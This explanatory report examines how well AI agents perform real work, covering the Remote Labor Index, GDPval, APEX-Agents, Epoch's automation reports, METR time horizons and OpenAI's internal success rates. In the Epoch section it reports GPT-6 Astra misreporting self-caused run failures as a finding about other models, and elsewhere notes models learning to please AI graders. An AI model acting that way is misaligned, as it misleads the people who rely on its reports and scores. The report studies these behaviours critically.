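| GPT-5.5 | 15 projects (6.3%) | 43 projects (17.9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 projects (8.3%) | 45 projects (18.8%) |

The judge overstated the scores by a factor of 2.9 for GPT-5.5 and 2.3 for Opus 4.8. If a company had used the judge to decide which of GPT-5.5's deliverables to send to clients, at least 28 of the 43 it approved would have been bad, because only 15 of all the deliverables were good.

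The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge fails for the same reason as the agents it judges. To see that the bathroom picture didn't come from the 3D model, the judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look around. An agent that can't use the program well enough to build a bathroom often can't inspect one. The judge's acceptance rates are far too high. It still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it can help researchers track progress.

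How much this matters for other tests depends on what the judge has to check. Confirming that a memo gives the right net present value is much easier than deciding whether an animation looks professional. But even on GDPval's office tasks, OpenAI's automated grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another, and OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for them.

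Models may also learn to produce what AI graders like. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is very good at this and often misses what the user wanted. This impression comes from using the model and reading other people's reactions, not from measurement. If it is right, a judge calibrated on older models would overrate newer ones even more.

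### GDPval and APEX-Agents

For GDPval, OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. People in these occupations do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quote that meets World Health Organization standards. In another, a government employee answers a question about a retirement savings plan. Other experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie.

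In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the highest score. Experts preferred its work in 60% of comparisons and called another 14% a tie, for a total of 74%. The ordinary GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 50% and tied 21%. Brand and Burnham count ties as successes because a good piece of human work may leave little room for improvement. Counting ties also makes the score easier to compare with RLI's, where matching the freelancer also counts as success.

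APEX-Agents is Mercor's test of banking, consulting and legal work. The agent works in a simulated office with many irrelevant files, including duplicates and half-finished projects for other clients. One task is to work out what shareholders would receive if a company became a real estate investment trust, and another is to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law. About 90% of the tasks require only a text answer.

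| | RLI | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Origin | Finished freelance projects | Written by experts | Written by experts, then made harder for models |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Typical output | Images, video, audio, 3D models | Documents and spreadsheets | Text |
| Judge | People | People | A language model |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

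The APEX-Agents scores have risen quickly since then. In late September 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 75.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (73.5%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (68.6%). Each figure is uncertain by almost five percentage points, so the order could easily be different. The comparison with February's 30% is also doubtful, because Mercor has since released a new version of the task set. The original tasks were all public, so developers could have trained on them or on similar ones.

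OpenAI has also revised its GDPval test. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes GDPval v2 as an internal test with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. The figure comes from OpenAI, and a gain over an earlier model doesn't show how close either model's work is to a professional's.

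Critics outside OpenAI think the original GDPval has become too easy. The research firm SemiAnalysis argues in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Dylan Patel, 2026) that OpenAI designed the test before agents worked well, and that it can't properly evaluate today's strongest models. SemiAnalysis built its own test, GDPx, with specialists in eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law. The best model scored 12% at launch in early November 2026, and almost every model scored zero on the finance and law tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead later that month.

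Agents that score zero in law may still be able to do some legal work. SemiAnalysis wanted tasks difficult enough to challenge the strongest models, and APEX-Agents also revised its tasks to make them harder. Choosing hard tasks is useful for comparing models, but it makes the score a poor estimate of how much ordinary work an agent could do. RLI is better in this respect because its main exclusions depend on whether evaluators can judge a project, not on how hard a model finds it.

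### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

The most important reason is probably that the two benchmarks require different kinds of output. A GDPval task usually ends in a document or spreadsheet, which a language model can produce with text and code. Most RLI projects end in something that people look at or listen to, and Brand and Burnham describe AI models as generally weak at tasks that go beyond text. RLI's early successes partly fit this explanation, since they included written reports and code for charts. The difference is larger because Photoshop and Fusion 360, a popular design program, don't run on the researchers' Linux desktop, so agents had to use less capable alternatives.

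Brand and Burnham also mention that projects take people about four times as long in RLI as in GDPval, but length can't explain much of a gap between 4% and 74%. When the Center for AI Safety later grouped RLI projects by how long they took the freelancers, agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. (METR's time-horizon method therefore doesn't work on RLI, because it assumes that longer tasks are harder for agents.) For example, an agent can fail to transcribe a piece of music that takes a skilled person little time, yet may finish hours of human work on digital art in minutes. Among projects of the same kind, longer ones could still be harder for agents.

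The two benchmarks also define success differently. GDPval's experts choose the better of two pieces of work, whereas RLI's evaluators also judge whether a client would accept the agent's version. If two price quotes both contain errors that make them unusable, a GDPval expert can still prefer the model's, which then counts as a win. Nobody has measured how much GDPval scores are raised by such wins or by the judges' possible preference for surface polish. One way to find out would be to show the experts only the model's work and ask whether they would send it to a client without changes.

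How strictly the work is judged probably matters a lot, even for documents and spreadsheets. On most of the month-end tasks in Mercor's accounting test, no model met every criterion. Those tasks are probably harder than most of GDPval, so strictness probably doesn't explain the whole difference in results. But the law firm can't use accounts with the wrong balance, even if an expert prefers them to a colleague's.

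### Epoch AI tests agents on its own work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a test from February 2026, in which Anson Ho had agents attempt three tasks that he or his colleagues at the research institute had already done. As a member of staff, Ho could judge the work better than most outsiders could. The agents failed all three tasks. Ho forecast that they would no longer do so by the end of the decade.

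Epoch AI has since turned this into a regular series, the Epoch Automation Reports. It covers five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The agents have to find context and use tools as an employee would, and staff score the results against the criteria they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to an agent.

In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the highest average score, 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that the criteria agents meet may be the easier ones, so the score doesn't put them 65% of the way to doing the work. They say Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it.

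In one of their examples, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, when its own setup had caused them. Even if the rest of the experiment had met most of the criteria, this one failure would have left a reader with a false conclusion. An employee checking the report would have had to notice the problem, correct the setup and rerun the experiment.

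Agents generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. For example, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style when it designed a chart, but it included so much information that the chart was hard to read. Epoch AI's designer made a simple one. Adding a rule to the brief might not have prevented the agent's mistake, because part of a designer's skill is judging what to leave out.

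The agents did worse here than on GDPval, even though the models are much newer and the work is also largely research, writing and analysis. That makes it hard to read GDPval's 74% as the share of office tasks that a company could hand over. But Epoch AI's test covers only a handful of tasks at one small institute, whose staff both set the criteria and score the work. "Rejected or revised" is also a demanding standard, since a colleague's draft often needs a few changes before publication. An agent that produces a mostly finished draft could still save a good deal of time, as long as checking the draft doesn't take longer than writing it.

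AI agents can meet the standard on at least one task. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making exercise from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the institute now partly automates that step. If the institute removes tasks once agents can do them, only tasks that agents can't do will remain, and the average score will understate progress. A fair comparison over several years would keep the completed tasks in the total.

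The next models still fell short on the tasks that remained. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were then the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, so general ability, at least as that index measures it, was not yet enough for this work.

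### One brief and one delivery

RLI's projects are real jobs, but the agent may get a more complete brief than the freelancer did. Each freelancer supplied the brief and files after finishing the work, and the researchers asked for anything that was missing. The brief can therefore include details that the freelancer originally had to ask the client for, such as the size of a bathroom window.

GDPval's tasks also give the model all the information it needs, except what it can find on the web. Brand and Burnham think APEX-Agents is more realistic in this respect, because the agent has to find the right documents among many irrelevant ones. But its tasks are still isolated from the company's policies, strategy and other business. They add that the test designers may have made the data simpler by removing private information. In GDPval's medical equipment task, for example, the account manager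 can prepare a correct quote from the price list, but a real account manager might also know that the customer always pays late or that a director has already promised a discount.

In their February 2026 review, Brand and Burnham compare all three tests with SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in existing software. That test covers a narrow part of a programmer's job, and a high score didn't mean that an agent could do the rest. Epoch AI's later tests include more of the surrounding context, but they also divide the job into separate tasks that somebody else has chosen.

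RLI also doesn't test how well an agent handles a client's changing requests. Suppose an agent's advertisement for the tree-care company is as good as the freelancer's. The owner watches it and asks for her new truck in the second scene, then decides that the truck looks wrong and that the ending should be calmer. A freelancer has to work out what she wants and change the video without spoiling the parts she likes. RLI's critic agent can ask for revisions, but it only has the original brief to go by, so it can't add or change requests as the owner does. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could complete all 240 projects and still do worse than people at the kinds of work RLI leaves out.

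## What happens to success as tasks get longer and harder to check?

On the Remote Labor Index, which mixes very different kinds of work, agents were about as likely to succeed at long projects as at short ones. Length predicts success much better in software engineering, where METR does most of its testing. METR's results underlie many forecasts that agents will soon complete projects that take people months.

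METR and OpenAI published seemingly conflicting figures within days of each other in November 2026. In METR's tests, leading models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. At OpenAI, agents working alone failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that the company's researchers gave them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains how researchers calculate it. They record how long skilled people take to do each task, then have a model attempt the same tasks and estimate how its chance of success depends on the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%, or 80% for the stricter version.

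METR uses a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% to 0%, and measures human time on a logarithmic scale. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/T)^{b}}.$$

*b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the scale is logarithmic, each doubling of task length lowers the odds of success by the same factor, whether from 10 minutes to 20 or from 10 hours to 20. The 80% horizon is the 50% horizon, *T*, divided by 4 to the power 1/*b*, which is a quarter of *T* when *b* = 1 and about an eighth when *b* = 0.66. An agent with *b* = 0.66 and a 50% horizon of four hours would complete about 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

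A four-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, and only for tasks like the ones METR chose. It doesn't mean that the agent can do everything a person can do in four hours, or that it works for four hours, since it may finish in ten minutes.

The method works reasonably well for those tasks. METR reports in its 2025 summary of the research, also called *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, that the time a task takes a person strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. METR suggests that agents fail more often because they have trouble with long sequences of actions than because they lack the skill for any single step.

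### From 30 seconds to a working week

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's rounded estimates for some of the leading models since ChatGPT.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Late 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

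(GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models in January with a larger set of tasks, and the new values were mostly within the old margins of error.)

The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6. This apparent acceleration is uncertain because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Starting from GPT-5's three hours, the lower figure would mean a doubling every eight months and the upper one every six weeks. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

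The interval was so wide because METR can only estimate a model's horizon if the model fails a fair number of tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so there was little evidence of its limits. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the task set as nearly saturated. By May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached a horizon of about 16 hours.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the excitement over Mythos was premature. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the same tasks would still challenge the model if METR required 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%, since Mythos's 80% horizon was only about four hours. Measuring a 95% or 99% horizon would require many more short tasks, because otherwise a handful of failures, some perhaps due to faulty tasks, would largely determine the result.

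In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models on work relevant to AI research. The new test set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks than the old one. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the main results, citing the technology publication The Information. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at the usual 50% success rate. The length of task that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth in a year.

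METR estimated most of the human times in the new set because measuring them would be very expensive. Having three people attempt each of 50 week-long tasks would take about three years of skilled work. If the estimates are all too high by the same factor, the horizons are too high as well, but the doubling time is unaffected. If the estimates are more exaggerated for longer tasks, the doubling time is wrong too. The estimates could also be too low, since people often underestimate how long a big project will take.

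### Tidy tasks

Real work is often less tidy than METR's tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists some differences that METR acknowledged in 2025. A computer can score every METR task, which leaves less room for value judgments. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, seldom has to conserve a limited resource, and rarely faces serious consequences for a single mistake. Witkin also objects that METR timed very few people, mostly from its own circle, and concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

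That goes too far. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, every time horizon would be off by a similar factor, but an error of a factor of two can't explain a rise from 30 seconds to several hours. The realism objection is more serious, because progress on tidy tasks may not carry over to untidy ones. Lee notes that people at work may not even agree afterwards whether the result is good.

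There is some evidence that AI progress has recently sped up more on tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check answers. It found no clear speed-up on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools, but there was too little early data to rule one out. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

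### Two tests of judgment

METR included tasks with no answer key in its November update because they are relevant to automating AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks.

In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. They are well placed to judge because designing evaluations is part of their job. They considered none of them useful, but the designs had improved. METR rated the performance of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and that of models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

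Those two findings fit together if the bar is lower than usefulness, for example if an idea can meet it by being worth discussing, even though nobody would build it. A count of useful designs stays at zero until a model produces one, however much the designs improve before then. Scores for partial success are therefore better for tracking progress, though the count is closer to what an employer cares about. The zero would also be easier to interpret alongside the share of METR employees' own ideas that their colleagues find useful, since most research proposals by people also lead to nothing useful.

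In the other task, the roles were reversed, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Agents need this ability whenever they review reasoning that no program can check, including their own. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge showed a similar weakness when it approved far too many freelance deliverables.

Neither test supports a forecast. The set contains only a few judgment tasks, and Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks "are much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The change in ratings over a year suggests that the ability to design evaluations is improving, but it doesn't indicate how long the improvement will take to produce something METR can use.

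### Agents on OpenAI's own research

OpenAI has also recorded how often agents succeed at the work its employees give them, first in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and then in an update published two months later under the same main title. In the update, OpenAI estimates that agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

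The rates varied widely by type of work. Three of the figures below come from OpenAI's update, and the other two come from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of task | Unaided success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
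| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Ease of checking doesn't explain this order very well. Engineers can automatically test much of the code that serves a model, by confirming that it gives the right output and measuring its speed, yet agents did worst at this work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates for broader categories between August and October, including 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. A message to colleagues is usually a smaller job than a change to a large serving system, with fewer parts that can break.

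Tasks that are hard to check may also be held to a different standard of success. People notice when an agent's code crashes, but a researcher may accept a summary of an experiment that leaves out an important exception and count it as a success. A high success rate on such tasks could therefore partly reflect unnoticed mistakes. TechRadar says that work that looks finished can contain errors that take people a lot of work to correct.

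Researchers value the agents despite their failure rate. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 said they would rather have OpenAI's latest internal model than a mid-career engineer working with a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). A researcher can start several agents at once, discard the bad results and step in when one gets stuck. An agent that fails half its tasks can therefore be very useful to an expert who supervises it, even if it can't replace her.

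The researchers also said that agents lack research taste, and they credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after a change Codex suggested. These are a few people's recollections, but they are consistent with METR's ratings of evaluation designs.

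Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it announced its model Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September. It covers only one period, so it shows no trend. According to the technology writer and investor Ramez Naam, the chart shows Google's 80% horizon is about nine minutes.

### Minutes or hours?

Naam argued in November, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, that the benchmarks are badly misleading about what agents can do at work. After adjusting OpenAI's data, he put the company's 80% horizon at 16 minutes. He estimated that the best models' 80% horizons on METR's scale would be about nine hours, or 33 times OpenAI's figure, and about six hours, or 41 times Google's. He also found that the horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario, which assumed very fast progress in AI coding, was more than 100 times too long.

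Naam estimated the six and nine hours, which METR didn't measure, using a rule of thumb that every five extra points on the Epoch Capabilities Index double the 80% horizon. The rule comes from models that METR had already tested, so it may not hold for stronger ones. If it made a model's horizon four times too long, a 33-fold gap would really be about eightfold. Mythos's 80% horizon of about four hours on METR's tasks doesn't depend on the rule. It is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 27 times Google's nine, so most of the gap is probably real.

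Naam's figure for OpenAI is also plausible. Suppose that the typical task in each of OpenAI's two bands takes a person about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. A curve of METR's shape through the two success rates then gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
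| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because the 80% horizon lies far outside the two bands. The implied 80% horizon would be 26 minutes if agents had succeeded at 48% of the shorter tasks in October instead of 46%, and about 10 minutes if they had succeeded at 37% of the longer tasks instead of 35%. The same changes would leave the 50% horizon between 2 hours 6 minutes and 2 hours 33 minutes.

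The threshold matters for Naam's claim that the gap is growing. In this rough calculation, the 80% horizon hardly changes between March and October, while the 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would give 3.8-fold growth over the same period. So agents at OpenAI improved more slowly than the benchmark trend at both thresholds, but the difference is much smaller at 50%.

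### Failures that have nothing to do with length

Some work tasks fail because the instructions are ambiguous, the task is impossible or a tool breaks. Naam raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for such cases, since METR's tasks are meant to be clear and solvable. The adjustment is reasonable, but nobody knows how large it should be, and its size matters a great deal at the 80% success level.

An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours on tidy tasks and *b* = 0.66 has an 80% horizon of about 4.9 hours. If 15% of tasks in a real company fail for reasons unrelated to their length, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. That cuts its 80% horizon to 36 minutes, an eighth of what it was. Its 50% horizon falls from 40 hours to about 23.

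An agent can therefore have a low 80% horizon and still be quite capable on long tasks. The failures still matter to an employer, but clearer instructions, better access to files or an agent that asks questions may fix them. A person would also fail some of these tasks on the first attempt. OpenAI's success rates would be easier to interpret if the company had given a sample of the same tasks to researchers without agents and recorded how often they succeeded and how long they took.

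### Whose hours?

METR's human times are for skilled people who are new to the project. OpenAI's estimates are presumably for people like its own staff, who know the code. Naam says an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast as a generally skilled programmer. If experts were ten times as fast on every task, the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold and the 41-fold gap to about fourfold. Naam is right that even a tenfold difference wouldn't fully explain either gap, but it could explain most of both.

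Suppose a law firm's bookkeeper can reconcile an account in one hour and a capable newcomer needs eight. An agent that can only just do this job has a time horizon of eight hours if we measure the task by the newcomer's time, but one hour if we measure it by the bookkeeper's. The newcomer's time is the relevant measure for a client hiring a freelancer for a single project. An employer thinking of replacing an experienced employee needs the bookkeeper's time instead, and METR's headline figures are much too optimistic for that purpose because they are based on times more like the newcomer's.

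### Which tasks, and who decides that they succeeded?

OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and their choices may change as the agents improve. OpenAI warns that this could account for part of the rise in success. Suppose researchers delegated only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs (79% success) and writing serving code (25%). If monitoring grew from 20% to 40% of the tasks, overall success would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

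Selection is unlikely to explain the whole rise on two-to-four-hour tasks. In the same example, going from 25% to 46% would require monitoring to grow from nothing to almost two fifths of all the tasks. Selection could also hide some of the progress, because people who find that agents can do easy tasks tend to try harder ones, which would lower the success rate. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids this problem because every model gets the same work. But METR had to choose those tasks too, and Naam thinks the need for automatic scoring favours clear-cut ones.

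The success rates are estimates. The newsletter The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's September charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If agents clearly succeed at 40 tasks out of 100 and clearly fail 40, leaving out the other 20 gives a rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September report needed human intervention. OpenAI changed its method for the November update and describes the successes in that update as work that agents completed on their own, so the two reports' figures aren't directly comparable.

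Of these weaknesses, unnoticed mistakes would make the real horizon even shorter, while impossible tasks and hard assignments would make it longer, so Naam's figures of 33 and 41 are too precise. His broader point holds up better. The strongest agents are far less dependable on a company's own work than their benchmark results suggest, and a horizon of a working week doesn't mean a company can hand over a week's work without checking it.

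### A lower curve that is still rising

A low success rate doesn't by itself indicate a ceiling. If the transformer architecture prevented agents from completing four-to-eight-hour research tasks alone, their success rate should stay near zero or level off even as training and tools improve. At OpenAI, it rose from 13% to 35% in seven months. Some of that increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegated, but METR found continued growth on a set of tasks that doesn't depend on researchers' choices.

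Despite the rise so far, success could still level off at, say, 70%, because the remaining tasks need knowledge that nobody has written down or judgment that training doesn't teach. Neither OpenAI's data nor METR's would show this in advance, since curves that level off and curves that keep rising look much alike early on.

Agents at work have horizons 33 times shorter than the benchmarks already suggest, a gap of about five doublings. How soon they might close it depends on which trend continues. It would take a year and a half at METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, a little over two years at the rate implied by OpenAI's 50% horizon, and about eight years at the rate implied by the 80% horizon. The eight-year estimate rests on an increase from 13 minutes to 16, which is well within the error of the calculation.

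OpenAI or Google could narrow the range by giving each new model the same set of real assignments, with their original files and instructions. Employees who hadn't seen the results would judge whether they could use the work without changes. If success on these assignments stopped rising while benchmark scores kept climbing, the companies would have found something that the benchmarks don't measure.

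## Do the failures come from the architecture or from training and tools?

An agent's mistake doesn't by itself show whether the architecture, the training or the tools caused it. Suppose the law firm's agent books a court fee as an expense, although the client should repay it. The network may be unable to keep track of so many entries at once, its training may not have included this kind of ledger, or the harness may have dropped the page that explains the rule before the agent needed it.

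Finding the cause of a failure requires changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. If the same weights succeed in a different harness, the old harness was part of the problem. If further training of the same network removes the failure, the architecture already allowed the task. An architectural cause is harder to establish, because the failure has to persist through both changes and, ideally, a different architecture trained equally well has to succeed. Companies seldom publish comparisons this controlled, and a new model usually differs from the last one in its size, data and training, and possibly in its architecture.

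A failure can also have more than one cause. For instance, either a network with its own memory or a harness that keeps better notes could stop an agent from forgetting. An employer mainly needs to know whether the problem can be fixed without a new architecture.

### Predicting text without a model of the world

Besides arguing that a language model's errors accumulate, LeCun thinks it lacks a *world model*, an internal picture of a situation from which a system can predict what each possible action would lead to. He thinks an intelligent system needs such a picture, and that learning to predict the next piece of text doesn't provide it.

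LeCun has not softened this view. In July 2026, he said that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but won't lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In September, he told an audience in Paris that they were not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, 2026, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”*). He now runs AMI Labs, which is building an alternative, so he has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, as OpenAI has in the opposite one.

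Part of LeCun's argument is about data. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* gives his estimate that a typical model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read at twelve hours a day. A four-year-old has taken in more raw data than that through sight and touch. But the amount of raw data is a poor measure of how much can be learned from it, because each moment of vision mostly repeats the one before.

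The argument also covers less remote knowledge work than it may seem to. Ledgers and contracts are sequences of symbols, and LeCun agrees that language models handle those well. The argument applies better to the engagement ring and bathroom tasks in the Remote Labor Index, where agents have to get shapes and spaces right, although scores have risen quickly there too.

In the same interview, LeCun made the stronger claim that a language model has enormous memory and retrieval ability but doesn't invent new solutions. Recent mathematics is evidence against this, because a model can't retrieve a proof that nobody has written. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped lower it to 186. LeCun could accept this and still maintain that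 such models don't understand the physical world, since a proof is also a sequence of symbols.

### Reliable only near the examples

Gary Marcus instead argues that neural networks generalise unreliably. In the 1990s he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even numbers, which all end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it failed to copy the final 1. A person would have seen the rule at once, but the network had learned something that worked only for inputs like its examples.

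In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discussed a language model with 2 billion parameters trained on 50 million arithmetic records. He argued that no amount of such data would make it truly understand multiplication. He wrote that a 70% success rate is excellent for free throws in basketball but not for multiplication, where 47,323 × 19,223 has only one right answer.

Marcus's remedy is a *neurosymbolic* system, which combines a neural network with explicit rules of the kind programmers write. In an interview described in Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he said that AI companies have been building such systems since late 2023, without admitting it, by surrounding their models with conventional code. He thinks they are protecting their egos and a simple story that attracts investors.

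Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, contains a lot of conventional code. Its source, which Anthropic accidentally published in March 2026, ran to more than 500,000 lines. Infobae cites a university study that classed 98.4% of it as infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. But the number of lines doesn't measure how much each part contributes. A payroll program, for example, may have thousands of lines for its menus and a dozen for the tax calculation.

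Marcus and the companies mostly disagree about how to describe this. If a network needs rules around it to work reliably, Marcus can fairly say that the network alone was not enough. But an agent is a model plus its harness, so once the two together can do a job reliably, the transformer doesn't prevent agents from doing that job.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, blames the design more directly. In Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, he argues that current methods train feedforward circuits, which pass information through a fixed series of stages. He says these circuits represent many concepts badly, so they have to be huge, need vast amounts of data and still have gaps. As evidence, he points out that ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs.

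Researchers have looked for the cause of those defeats by changing one thing at a time. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues gave a leading Go program extra training against the winning tricks, and separately replaced its network with a transformer. Neither change protected it against newly trained opponents. The original network was not a transformer, so the weakness isn't peculiar to transformers. It may well come from something that both designs share, as Russell thinks, or from how they learn the game. Exposing it also took an opponent that was searching for weaknesses, which a bookkeeper's AI agent seldom faces.

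### What the 76% agreed with

People who blame the architecture often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society. The society asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at any intellectual task. Of those who answered, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

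Fortune (2025) presented this as support for LeCun, and Live Science reported it as a judgment on language models. But the question covers all current approaches and doesn't mention transformers. It also asks about scaling up, which many people would take to mean more data and computing power, not new ways of training. AGI is a much higher standard than doing remote work as well as a professional. Someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect transformer agents to close the law firm's books next year.

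The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with a physical body, so the 76% is probably a share of those who chose the AGI questions, not of all 475. Among those who chose reasoning, 62% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning, which is close to Marcus's view.

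*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists general problems with such surveys. The wording of a question can change the answers substantially, respondents may be more optimistic about AI than the field as a whole, and nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. The AAAI panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when agents could do much less than they can now.

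According to The Decoder, the panel also found that current architectures struggle with long-term planning, can't learn continuously and lack the structured memory of past events that people have. These findings are more useful than the 76% figure because each can be tested. Agents with notes and searchable histories already make up for some of the missing memory.

### How a model learns from checked answers

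The case for training rests largely on *reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks*. Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at programming. Training then goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer collects thousands of problems, each with tests that a correct program must pass.
2. The model makes several attempts at a problem, writing out its reasoning each time.
3. A computer runs the tests and gives each attempt a reward, 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
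4. The training software makes every token in the better attempts slightly more likely and every token in the worse ones slightly less likely.
5. The updated model goes on to the next problems.

In one common method, the size of the change depends on how an attempt compares with the others at the same problem:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

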